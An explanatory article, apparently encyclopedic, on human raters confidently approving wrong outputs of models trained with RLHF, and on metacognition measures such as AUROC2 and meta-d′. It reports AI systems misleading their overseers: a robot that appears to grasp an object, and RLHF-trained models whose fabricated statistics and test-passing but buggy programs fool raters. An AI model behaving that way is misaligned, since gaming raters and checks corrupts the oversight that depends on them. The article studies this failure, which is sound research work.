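# Rater confidence when approving incorrect outputs of feedback-trained models

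## What is a confident false approval?

A confident false approval occurs when a person checking an AI model's output confidently judges a wrong output to be correct. For example, a computer science student might run three tests on a model-written program, see all three pass, and declare the program correct even though it fails on large inputs. In ordinary use, this mistake harms whoever relies on the program. If developers train the model on people's judgments, the training also rewards the model for a wrong output.

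The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one.

### How a label becomes a reward

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer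 a contractor would prefer by giving each answer a single score. In the last step, the model under training, known as the policy, answered a further set of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often train on the result of that check, and AI models now supply many of the labels that people once gave. But developers still use human raters. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models by selecting the outputs they prefer.

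Raters do not always compare outputs. Many applications ask for a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a single answer, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how to train a reward model directly on labels of that sort. Each label *y* is 1 if the rater called the output good and 0 if the rater called it bad. The reward model gives the output a score *r* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible on average:

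$$-\left[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

The loss shrinks as *r* approaches 1 for an approved output and as *r* approaches 0 for a rejected one. If raters approve 70 out of 100 outputs that the reward model cannot distinguish, the average loss for those outputs is smallest at *r* = 0.7. The score therefore estimates how likely a rater is to approve an output. The formula does not include correctness, which affects the score only as far as raters can detect it.

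A wrong output can receive a higher reward than a right one. Suppose the policy sometimes answers a hard question with a correct but laborious argument, which raters approve 60% of the time, and sometimes with a fluent but mistaken one, which they approve 70% of the time. A reward model that has learned those rates scores the mistaken argument higher, and the reinforcement step makes it more common. Random approval errors do less harm than errors caused by a feature that wrong outputs share, such as length or an assertive tone. If raters approve one wrong output in ten because they are tired, regardless of what it looks like, all wrong outputs gain a little reward, but correct ones usually still score higher.

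OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, from before the method was used for chatbots. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, which for one robot was to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object while holding nothing. An evaluator watching from that angle would have had little reason for doubt. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

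Better visibility and more time do not always help raters catch errors. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They count this among the problems that RLHF cannot fully overcome, since the reward model learns from what people approve and a policy can exploit any gap between that and what is good.

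### True and false approvals

Judging an approval false requires a better verdict to compare it with. Researchers call the best available verdict on whether an output is correct the gold label. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two kinds in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which reports that raters approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained on human feedback. For questions about long passages, the gold label was the answer chosen by a panel of three to five readers without a time limit. For programs, it was the result of a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. The raters had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and in a pilot study they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. A gold label can be wrong, since a program may pass 34 tests and still contain a bug, but it rests on far more checking than the rater could do.

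A true approval is a rater's judgment that a correct output is correct, and a false approval is the same judgment about an incorrect output. Both terms assume that there is a fact to be right or wrong about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers ask raters to do different jobs: sometimes to apply the developers' own standards to new cases, sometimes to speak for the public, and sometimes to give evidence about a fact. A gold label can show that a rater was wrong about a fact only in the last case. A rater who prefers the warmer of two replies has not made a factual error, and neither has one who picks the less bad of two wrong answers. The second situation is common enough that Lambert warns against reading the "chosen" answer in preference data as the correct one.

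In an invented example, a rater named Marta checks 160 programs, of which 80 are correct and 80 are incorrect according to the gold labels. She approves 100 and rejects 60. For each approval, she records how sure she is that she is right, always as either 95% or 80%.

| Marta's verdict | Program correct | Program incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, 95% sure | 48 | 12 |
| Approve, 80% sure | 12 | 28 |
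| Reject | 20 | 40 |

Marta has made 60 true approvals and 40 false ones. Her false approval rate, the share of incorrect outputs that she approves, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. This is easily confused with the share of her approvals that are false, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The two can differ much more. If a better model wrote only 8 incorrect programs out of 160, and Marta approved correct and incorrect programs at the same rates as before, her false approval rate would still be 50%, but only 4 of her 118 approvals, or about 3%, would be false.

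The 12 programs in the upper right cell are her confident false approvals. The cutoff for "confident" is a matter of choice. A rater who is 80% sure is fairly confident, and a study with a finer scale could set the cutoff elsewhere.

### The verdict and the doubt about it

The figures Marta writes next to her approvals are a different kind of judgment from the approvals. Similarly, a proofreader might pass a page for printing but pencil "not sure" in the margin. The note is about the decision to pass the page, and it can be apt even when that decision is wrong. If the page contains a misprint, the proofreader made a mistake but had good reason to hesitate, and an editor who saw the note could have asked a colleague to reread the page. If the page is clean, the decision was right and the hesitation was unnecessary.

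Psychologists call the verdict a type-1 judgment and the judgment about the verdict a type-2 judgment. They study type-2 judgments as part of metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) start from a two-by-two table of right or wrong verdicts and high or low confidence, like the upper part of Marta's. They call high confidence in a wrong verdict a "type 2 false alarm". A confident false approval is one kind, and a confident rejection of a correct output is another.

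Studies of AI output often use a single answer to record both a rater's verdict and their confidence in it. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, with options of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and counted anything above 50% as an approval. A rater who chose 75% had thus approved the output with some hesitation, and one who chose 25% had rejected it with about the same hesitation. Raters who chose 50% had not really given a verdict, but the researchers counted them as rejecting the output.

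### Three questions about the same approvals

Once raters have given both judgments, one can ask three things about their approvals:

- How sure are raters when they approve wrong outputs?
- Are they less sure then than when they approve correct ones?
- Are their stated percentages accurate, so that they are right 80% of the time when they say 80%?

Marta is very confident even when she is wrong. Her confidence averages 84.5% over the 40 false approvals and 92% over the 60 true ones, so she does tend to be less sure about the incorrect programs. But her percentages are too high. Only 80% of the approvals she marked 95% were right, and only 30% of those she marked 80% were.

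Suppose a colleague, Joel, approves the same 100 programs and marks each one "60% sure". He is much less confident than Marta in his false approvals, and his percentages are accurate, since 60 of the 100 approvals are right. But he has no idea which 60, and he gives false approvals the same mark as correct ones.

An engineer with time to recheck 40 of the 100 approvals would find more errors by using Marta's marks, even though she is the overconfident rater. Rechecking the 40 approvals that she marked 80% would uncover 28 false ones. Joel's marks don't help the engineer choose which programs to recheck, and 40 picked at random would contain 16 false approvals on average. Joel's figure would be the better guide to how many of the approvals to trust overall.

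Fleming and Lau make a similar point with an imaginary quiz player who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, but gets only 60% of the questions right. The player is badly overconfident but tells right answers from wrong ones very well. That ability is usually called type-2 sensitivity, and the accuracy of the percentages is called calibration. Psychologists have many formulas for type-2 sensitivity, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures of metacognitive ability. Rahnev treats a person's average confidence separately, because people can choose to stay at the high or low end of a scale without knowing any more or less about their own errors. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that some people are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are.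 A high figure from one rater is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since it may come from a persuasive wrong output or from a habit of giving high figures.

### Labels without a gold label

Marta's table has two columns only because someone knew which programs were correct. Developers who collect labels for training seldom know this. Wen and colleagues note that verdicts from experts without a time limit are too expensive for large-scale training, and anyone who could afford them for every output would have little need for ordinary raters. Without gold labels, the developer sees only the combined totals of 60 approvals marked 95%, 40 approvals marked 80% and 60 rejections, and has to guess which approvals are false.

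One common check is to give the same output to several raters and see whether they agree. This catches one person's slips, but it works less well for an output that misleads most people, because raters who agree may have missed the same bug. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. The program ratings that Wen and colleagues gathered are consistent with this warning, since one rater's ratings correlated with another's at 0.63 but with the gold label at only 0.49.

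The rater's own doubt is therefore one of the few remaining signs that an approval may be false. Recording it takes one more click, and it can differ between two outputs that every rater approved. Its value depends on the rater's type-2 sensitivity, because doubt spread evenly over correct and false approvals, like Joel's, doesn't help identify the false ones.

Standard training makes little use of such information even when raters supply it. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The developers then reduced each mark to a plain choice before training the reward model. Strength of preference is not quite the same as confidence in being right, but a pipeline that keeps only the verdict would discard a confidence mark too. Marta's 12 confident false approvals and her 28 more doubtful ones would all enter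 the training data with the label 1.

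## How can one measure whether raters know when they may be fooled?

Suppose a developer keeps raters' confidence marks and later pays for gold labels on every output the raters approved. The raters used the same five-option scale as Wen and colleagues, so each approval has a confidence mark of 75% or 100%. Batch A comes from one version of the model and batch B from a later one.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
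|---|---|---|
| True approvals marked 100% | 70 | 70 |
| True approvals marked 75% | 30 | 30 |
| False approvals marked 100% | 15 | 56 |
| False approvals marked 75% | 35 | 24 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 67% | 56% |
| Mean confidence | 89% | 93% |
| AUROC2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

According to the gold labels, a smaller share of the approvals in batch B is correct, and raters now give full confidence to wrong outputs as often as to right ones. Without those labels, batch B would look like progress, because raters approved 180 outputs instead of 150 and were more confident in their approvals on average.

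Figures like these require raters to state their confidence in each verdict. Asking them once, at the end of a session, how well they spot errors is not enough because, as Fleming and Lau point out, a single overall rating cannot distinguish raters who are reluctant to admit poor performance from those who are unaware of their errors.

### Type-2 rates and AUROC2

The simplest measures start from a cutoff for "confident", here a mark of 100%. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right verdicts that carry high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts that do. For approvals:

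$$H_2=\frac{\text{confident true approvals}}{\text{all true approvals}}\qquad F_2=\frac{\text{confident false approvals}}{\text{all false approvals}}$$

In batch A, *H*₂ is 0.70 and *F*₂ is 0.30, so a true approval was more than twice as likely as a false one to get the top mark. In batch B, both rates are 0.70. Unlike the false approval rate, *F*₂ measures how sure raters are once they have approved an incorrect output.

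The rates depend on the cutoff, so on a scale with more levels, researchers calculate them at each possible cutoff and plot each pair, with *F*₂ on the horizontal axis and *H*₂ on the vertical. The line through these points is the type-2 ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). If confidence carries no information about whether a verdict is right, the curve follows the diagonal. The better confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, the more the curve bows above the diagonal.

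AUROC2 is the area under that curve. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC2}=P(k_{\text{right}}>k_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(k_{\text{right}}=k_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here *k* is the confidence mark. Batch A has 100 × 50 = 5,000 pairs of one true and one false approval. The true approval has the higher mark in 70 × 35 = 2,450 of them, and the marks are equal in 2,100. AUROC2 is therefore (2,450 + 1,050) / 5,000 = 0.70. In batch B, the true approval has the higher mark in 1,680 of 8,000 pairs and the lower mark in another 1,680, which gives 0.50, the same as guessing. When approvals have only two marks, the formula reduces to (1 + *H*₂ − *F*₂) / 2. By that formula, Marta, the rater from the earlier example, has an AUROC2 of 0.75 for her approvals, and her colleague Joel, who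 marked everything 60%, has 0.50.

### Why approvals need their own analysis

Studies of metacognition usually calculate AUROC2 over all of a person's verdicts, which can be misleading when the worry is about false approvals. Suppose the raters of batch B also rejected 120 outputs, 100 of them correctly with 100% confidence and 20 wrongly with 75% confidence. Their confidence would perfectly separate correct rejections from wrong ones, but it would still give no indication of which approvals were wrong. AUROC2 over all 300 verdicts would nevertheless be about 0.65, and a reader might conclude that these raters have some idea when they are being fooled.

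Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the method for analyzing each kind of verdict separately, called response-specific analysis. They show that the overall type-2 rates are weighted averages of the rates for each response, so a strong result for rejections can hide a weak one for approvals. Averaging can also make a rater's insight look weaker than it is. In one of their calculations, an ideal observer applies the same standard of confidence to both responses and has a type-2 hit rate of 0.59 at a false-alarm rate of 0.14. If the observer is stricter about confidence for one response and looser for the other, the overall hit rate drops to 0.54 at the same false-alarm rate, even though the observer has the same evidence.

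### How much could the rater have known?

A low AUROC2 has two possible causes. The rater may have had grounds for doubt and ignored them, or the output may have offered none. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case of the second, a person who answers at chance. That person's right answers are lucky guesses, so they could not tell them from the wrong ones by introspection.

Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of decisions under uncertainty, allows researchers to take this into account. It assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of its quality, which the model treats as a number. The impressions left by correct outputs form a bell curve, and those left by incorrect outputs form another bell curve of the same width, centered lower down. The rater approves whenever the impression exceeds a threshold *c*. The distance between the two centers, in standard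 deviations, is the type-1 sensitivity *d′*. Researchers can work out both quantities from *H*₁, the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, and *F*₁, the false approval rate:

$$d'=z(H_1)-z(F_1)\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H_1)+z(F_1)\right]$$

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If *d′* is 0, the rater cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A negative *c* means the rater approves readily.

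In the model, a rater marks an approval as confident when the same impression also exceeds a higher threshold, *c*₂. The type-2 rates for approvals then follow from *d′* and the thresholds:

$$H_2=\frac{\Phi(d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(d'/2-c)}\qquad F_2=\frac{\Phi(-d'/2-c_2)}{\Phi(-d'/2-c)}$$

Φ is the inverse of *z* and gives the share of the bell curve below a given position. In each fraction, the denominator is the share of outputs that look good enough to approve, and the numerator is the share that look good enough to approve with confidence.

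These formulas describe an ideal rater, whose confidence uses everything that went into the verdict. To find meta-*d′*, researchers run the calculation backwards. They look for the value of *d′* that would give an ideal rater the same type-2 performance as the real one, while holding *c*/*d′* at the real rater's level. The M-ratio compares the two sensitivities:

$$\text{M-ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

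An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the verdict. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that information between the verdict and the confidence rating. Maniscalco and Lau illustrate such a loss with a simulated observer whose *d′* was 2. They added random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the observer's impression before it rated its confidence. Meta-*d′* was 1.07, so the M-ratio was just over one half. Other faults could produce the same value, so the M-ratio alone does not identify the cause of the loss.

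Applying this to the two batches also requires knowing how many outputs the raters rejected. Suppose each batch held 125 correct outputs and 300 incorrect ones. Raters approved 80% of the correct outputs in both batches, but their false approval rate rose from 17% in batch A to 27% in batch B, so *d′* fell from 1.81 to 1.46. Because the outputs of batch B were harder to judge, some fall in AUROC2 was to be expected. An ideal rater who gave the top mark to 70% of true approvals would also have given it to 29% of false approvals in batch A and 35% in batch B, for an AUROC2 of 0.70 and 0.67. The actual raters gave it to 30% and 70% of false approvals. They were close to ideal in batch A, with an M-ratio near 1. In batch B their meta-*d′* for approvals was 0, and greater difficulty explains only 0.03 of the 0.20 fall in AUROC2.

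That calculation used only approvals. Researchers likewise obtain the response-specific meta-*d′* by fitting the model only to the confidence marks for one response. When Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose confidence was noisier for one response than for the other, the response-specific values were 0.77 and 1.56. The ordinary meta-*d′* for the same data was 1.17, which described neither response well.

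A gap between approvals and rejections can also have causes other than the rater's self-knowledge. The standard model assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect outputs vary equally. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose impressions varied more for one kind of stimulus than for the other, with no added noise in the confidence ratings. The response-specific meta-*d′* was 2.40 for the response that named the more varied kind and 1.05 for the other. Incorrect programs may well be the more varied kind, since some crash at once and others contain a single subtle bug. If so, raters would seem to have less insight into their approvals than into their rejections even if they reported their doubts perfectly. Comparing approvals in one batch with approvals in another avoids much of this problem, as long as the variety of the outputs is the same in both.

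Researchers have begun to apply these measures to AI systems' own confidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, estimated meta-*d′* for three language models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. They criticize almost all earlier studies of this kind for using measures such as AUROC2 without taking *d′* into account, because a difference between two models may then reflect only how good they are at the task. The same criticism would apply to a comparison of raters before and after a model is retrained.

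A study may not calculate a measure the way its name suggests. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), an experiment on how language models use confidence scales, calculates meta-*d′* as *z*(*H*₂) − *z*(*F*₂). Fleming and Lau call that quantity type-2 *d′* and advise against it. The formula treats the impressions behind right and wrong verdicts as two complete bell curves of equal width, but the approval threshold cuts both curves off.

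### Calibration error and the Brier score

The measures so far don't depend on whether the percentages are accurate. AUROC2 would be the same if the raters had written "fairly sure" and "very sure" instead. With percentages, one can also check calibration.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes:

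$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Group *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* verdicts, with accuracy acc*_b* and mean confidence conf*_b*. In batch A, 82% of the approvals that raters marked 100% confident were correct, as were 46% of those they marked 75%, so the error is 0.225. In batch B, 56% of the approvals were correct at each confidence level, and the error is 0.369.

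Anyone with gold labels for a sample can correct such errors afterwards by replacing each mark with the accuracy measured at that mark. In batch A, 100% would become 82% and 75% would become 46%. In batch B, both marks would become 56%, which is accurate but as uninformative as Joel's 60%. Li and Steyvers (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that recalibration can repair the percentages but does not improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The ranking matters to whoever acts on the marks. In their experiment, 110 people watched animations of colored dots and used an AI's advice to decide which color was most common. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence distinguished more sharply between its right and wrong answers.

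The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence *f*, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A wrong approval marked 100% costs a full point, and one marked 75% costs 0.5625. Fleming and Lau describe how to split the score into three parts, *O* + *C* − *R*. Writing acc for the accuracy of all the verdicts together:

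$$O=\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})\qquad C=\frac1N\sum_b n_b(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2\qquad R=\frac1N\sum_b n_b(\text{acc}_b-\text{acc})^2$$

*O* depends only on how often the verdicts are right. *C* is the calibration penalty, and *R*, called resolution, is a credit for giving different marks to approvals that differ in accuracy.

| | *O* | *C* | *R* | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 0.222 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
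| Batch B | 0.247 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.397 |

The total Brier score can mislead on its own. A rater who marked every approval in batch A 67% would score 0.222, better than the actual raters' 0.244, even though identical marks cannot show which approvals are false.

### Making honesty pay

All of this assumes that raters report their actual confidence. Pay can encourage or discourage honest reporting. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. It is called proper if people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

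The squared penalty in the Brier score is proper. Suppose a rater thinks that an approval has a chance *p* of being right, but reports *q*. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The rater cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A rater who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A penalty equal to the absolute difference between reported confidence and outcome rewards exaggeration. A rater who is 70% sure would expect to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 by honestly reporting 70%, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Anyone who is more than 50% sure does best by claiming to be certain. High confidence in false approvals could then come from the payment formula, so the bonuses that Wen and colleagues offered matter when interpreting their results.

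A proper scoring rule cannot help raters tell which of their approvals are wrong. If they have no idea, the best they can do is report their average accuracy as their confidence every time. The rule also works only for outputs that have gold labels, though raters need not know in advance which outputs those are.

### Task difficulty and readiness to approve

Rahnev tested how far the common measures depend on things other than self-knowledge, using data from experiments in which people made simple visual judgments, such as whether a grid held more X's or O's. From the hardest condition to the easiest, AUROC2 rose by more than two standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by less than a fifth of one. Rahnev recommends the M-ratio as the default measure but warns that it becomes unstable when *d′* is small, and suggests using tasks on which *d′* exceeds 1, or about 69% accuracy. Raters checking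 AI output can easily fall short of that. Marta approved 75% of the correct programs and 50% of the incorrect ones, so her *d′* is only 0.67.

Mixing easy and hard items also inflates the scores, and real batches of outputs are nearly always mixed. A developer should measure AUROC2 on the natural mixture to find out how many false approvals the marks would uncover, but a researcher studying whether raters have become worse at judging themselves has to compare outputs of similar difficulty.

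Readiness to approve can distort the result in a less obvious way. An ideal rater with a *d′* of 2, who approves outputs when the impression exceeds 0 and is confident when it exceeds 1, has a false approval rate of 16% and an AUROC2 for approvals of 0.73. If the rater becomes more lenient, approving above −1 and being confident above 0, the false approval rate rises to 50%, yet AUROC2 rises to 0.77 even though the rater has gained no insight. This happens because the extra approvals are outputs that the rater would previously have rejected. Most of them are wrong and get the lower confidence rating, so confidence separates true approvals from false ones slightly better.

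According to Fleming and Lau, Galvin and colleagues proved in 2003 that AUROC2 depends on the approval threshold as well as on *d′*. Rahnev found no clear effect of the threshold on any of the 17 measures, but that test had only ten participants.

AUROC2 can rise when people simply give higher confidence ratings, although *Measuring metacognitive performance* and *The future of metacognition research* both describe it as independent of a person's general preference for high or low ratings. Rahnev regrouped people's original ratings so that they leaned toward the high or the low end of the scale. AUROC2 was about half a standard deviation higher in the high-confidence version, and the M-ratio was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If a new model makes raters more confident about everything, a small rise in either measure is therefore weak evidence of better insight.

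### Coarse scales and pooled raters

Raters could choose between only two confidence levels for an approval, so the type-2 ROC curve has a single point between its ends and many comparisons are ties (42% of pairs in batch A). A rater who was 90% sure of one approval and 99% sure of another would have marked both 100%.

Rounding also affects calibration. Under the squared penalty, raters do best by choosing the option nearest to their real belief, so an honest rater would mark 100% for any belief above 87.5%. If that rater is 90% sure of each of many approvals and 90% of them are correct, the calibration error will be 0.10 even though the rater's beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

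Dai and Wang tested confidence scales with different numbers of levels on seven language models. The coarsest, with six levels from 0 to 5, gave the lowest type-2 sensitivity for every model, and a scale from 0 to 20 did better on average than one from 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, each of the six models whose answers they examined in detail gave its three most common values in 78% to 92% of cases. People may use scales differently, and the doubtful formula for meta-*d′* weakens the comparison, but the poor result with six levels is a reason for caution about the five-option scale, which gives raters only two levels of confidence.

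Pooling several raters' confidence marks before calculating AUROC2 can raise or lower the result. Suppose Ana marks all her true approvals 80% and all her false ones 70%, while Ben uses 95% and 85%. Each has a perfect AUROC2 of 1. If they contribute equally many approvals of each kind, the pooled figure is only 0.75, because Ben is more confident in his false approvals than Ana is in her true ones.

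Pooling can also make raters appear to have insight that none of them has. Suppose Ana is right about 90 of 100 approvals and marks them all 95%, and Ben is right about 50 of 100 and marks them all 70%. Neither can tell which of their own approvals are wrong, but the pooled AUROC2 is 0.74 because the better rater gave the higher marks. A developer might find that useful, but it is not evidence that raters know when they may be fooled. Testing that requires calculating the measure for each rater separately and then averaging. *HMeta-d* offers a more elaborate solution for the M-ratio. Its statistical model estimates the individuals and the group together, so the group's data help steady the estimates for people who gave few verdicts.

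### How many verdicts are enough?

Measuring metacognition takes a lot of data. Rahnev compared people's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. When each score rested on 50 trials, the two correlated at only 0.42 on average across the measures. With 100 trials, the correlation was 0.86. Scores from different days agreed much less well, at only 0.42 for the M-ratio even with 400 trials a day. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 or more for studies that compare individuals. Many trials are easier to run on language models, and Servajean and Servajean ran at least 10,000 per task.

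An analysis of approvals has less to work with than these totals suggest, since a rater who checks 100 outputs may make only ten false approvals. With two confidence marks, the standard error of AUROC2 is roughly

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{H_2(1-H_2)}{n_{\text{true}}}+\frac{F_2(1-F_2)}{n_{\text{false}}}}$$

where the two *n*'s are the numbers of true and false approvals. This gives 0.04 for batch A and 0.03 for batch B, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.50 is too large to be a plausible accident. The formula treats every approval as independent, and the real uncertainty is larger if a few raters or a few misleading outputs account for many of the false approvals.

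For a single rater who contributed ten true and five false approvals to batch A, the standard error of the score would be about 0.13, so a score of 0.70 would be hard to distinguish from guessing. Averaging the scores of 30 such raters would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, which is enough to show whether the group has insight into its false approvals, but not which raters do.

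## Did raters become more confident in wrong approvals after RLHF?

Wen and colleagues recorded how confident raters were in their judgments of a model's outputs before and after feedback training. Raters approved many more wrong outputs after the training, and on a reading task they approved more of them with full confidence. But the published results do not establish that raters were more confident, on average, when they approved a wrong output. Other researchers also dispute how closely the training resembled ordinary RLHF.

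### The tasks and the rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues reduced every question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles.

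The researchers started with two small open models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained these models to imitate example answers and then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For reading, a "task-specific" reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind.
- Also for reading, a "general" reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' replies.
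- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The researchers did not have enough human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they used none and designed a reward to imitate the raters in their pilot study, who had relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the later raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those raters' verdicts correlated with one another. Still, the programming result shows the effect of training a model on an imitation of raters' habits, rather than directly on their labels.

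### The raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They kept 35 after a ten-question trial, dropping people with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. The raters who remained were probably harder to fool than the average recruit.

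Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage on the screen, and ten minutes to judge a program, with a tool for running tests. The 50% option was labeled "unsure" and did not count as approval. The researchers did not tell raters which version of the model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

The researchers chose 250 questions per data set and collected ratings of both versions' outputs. Both versions were right on 100 of these questions and wrong on another 100. The false approval rates come only from the questions that both got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. The reading questions had only two options, so when both versions were wrong, they had chosen the same answer and differed only in their arguments for it.

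### More false approvals

The changes from before to after training were as follows:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
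| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| *p*-value for the rise in raters' error rates | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. With the general reward, the share of correct reading answers fell by 1.8 points while approvals rose by 9.4.

These figures make it possible to work out where the additional approvals came from. A rater can be wrong by approving an incorrect output or by failing to approve a correct one. If Δ*A*, Δ*E* and Δ*C* are the changes in the shares of outputs that raters approved, that they misjudged and that were correct, the change in the share of all outputs that were false approvals is

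$$\tfrac12\,(\Delta A+\Delta E-\Delta C)$$

For the general reward, false approvals rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 per 100 answers, which accounts for all but 0.1 of the 9.4 additional approvals. If accuracy on programming stayed the same, nearly all of the additional approvals there were false too. For the task-specific reward, the same assumption gives 10.8 more false approvals per 100 answers and 4.8 fewer true ones. If the raters had become more generous with everything, they would have approved more correct outputs as well.

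The raters also put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The false approval rates are based on roughly 100 questions per comparison. If each output received one rating and the ratings were independent, the increases would be about 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. But ten people rated all the programs, so the ratings were not fully independent and the programming result is less certain than this suggests. For that result, a test comparing each rater's error rates on the two versions gave a *p*-value of 0.049, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

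### What happened to confidence

Wen and colleagues call their results on confidence preliminary. On the reading task, raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in approvals made with 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs.

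Individual cases show how confident a misled rater could be. One answer to a reading question supported the wrong option with statistics that the researchers call fabricated, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In a programming task that asked for the longest word outside the parentheses in a text and the number of words inside them, the untrained model's program failed the first test that a rater tried. The trained model's program passed all four of the rater's tests, and the rater marked it correct with 100% confidence, but the program passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

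It is harder to tell whether such cases became typical. The researchers plotted the distribution of ratings for wrong outputs but did not test whether the change was statistically significant. The *p*-values in the table are only for error rates.

A bigger difficulty is that the plotted distribution covers all wrong outputs, including those that raters rejected. The share of wrong outputs that raters approve with full confidence is the product of two quantities:

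$$\text{share approved at 100\%}=\text{false approval rate}\times F_2$$

Here *F*₂ is the share of false approvals that carry the top mark. The product rises when raters approve more wrong outputs, even if *F*₂ stays the same. The next table shows two ways 100 wrong reading answers could have produced the reported pattern. The totals match the task-specific result, rounded to whole answers, but the split between the confidence marks is invented.

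| | Before | After, if *F*₂ is unchanged | After, if *F*₂ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved at 100% | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved at 75% | 21 | 33 | 20 |
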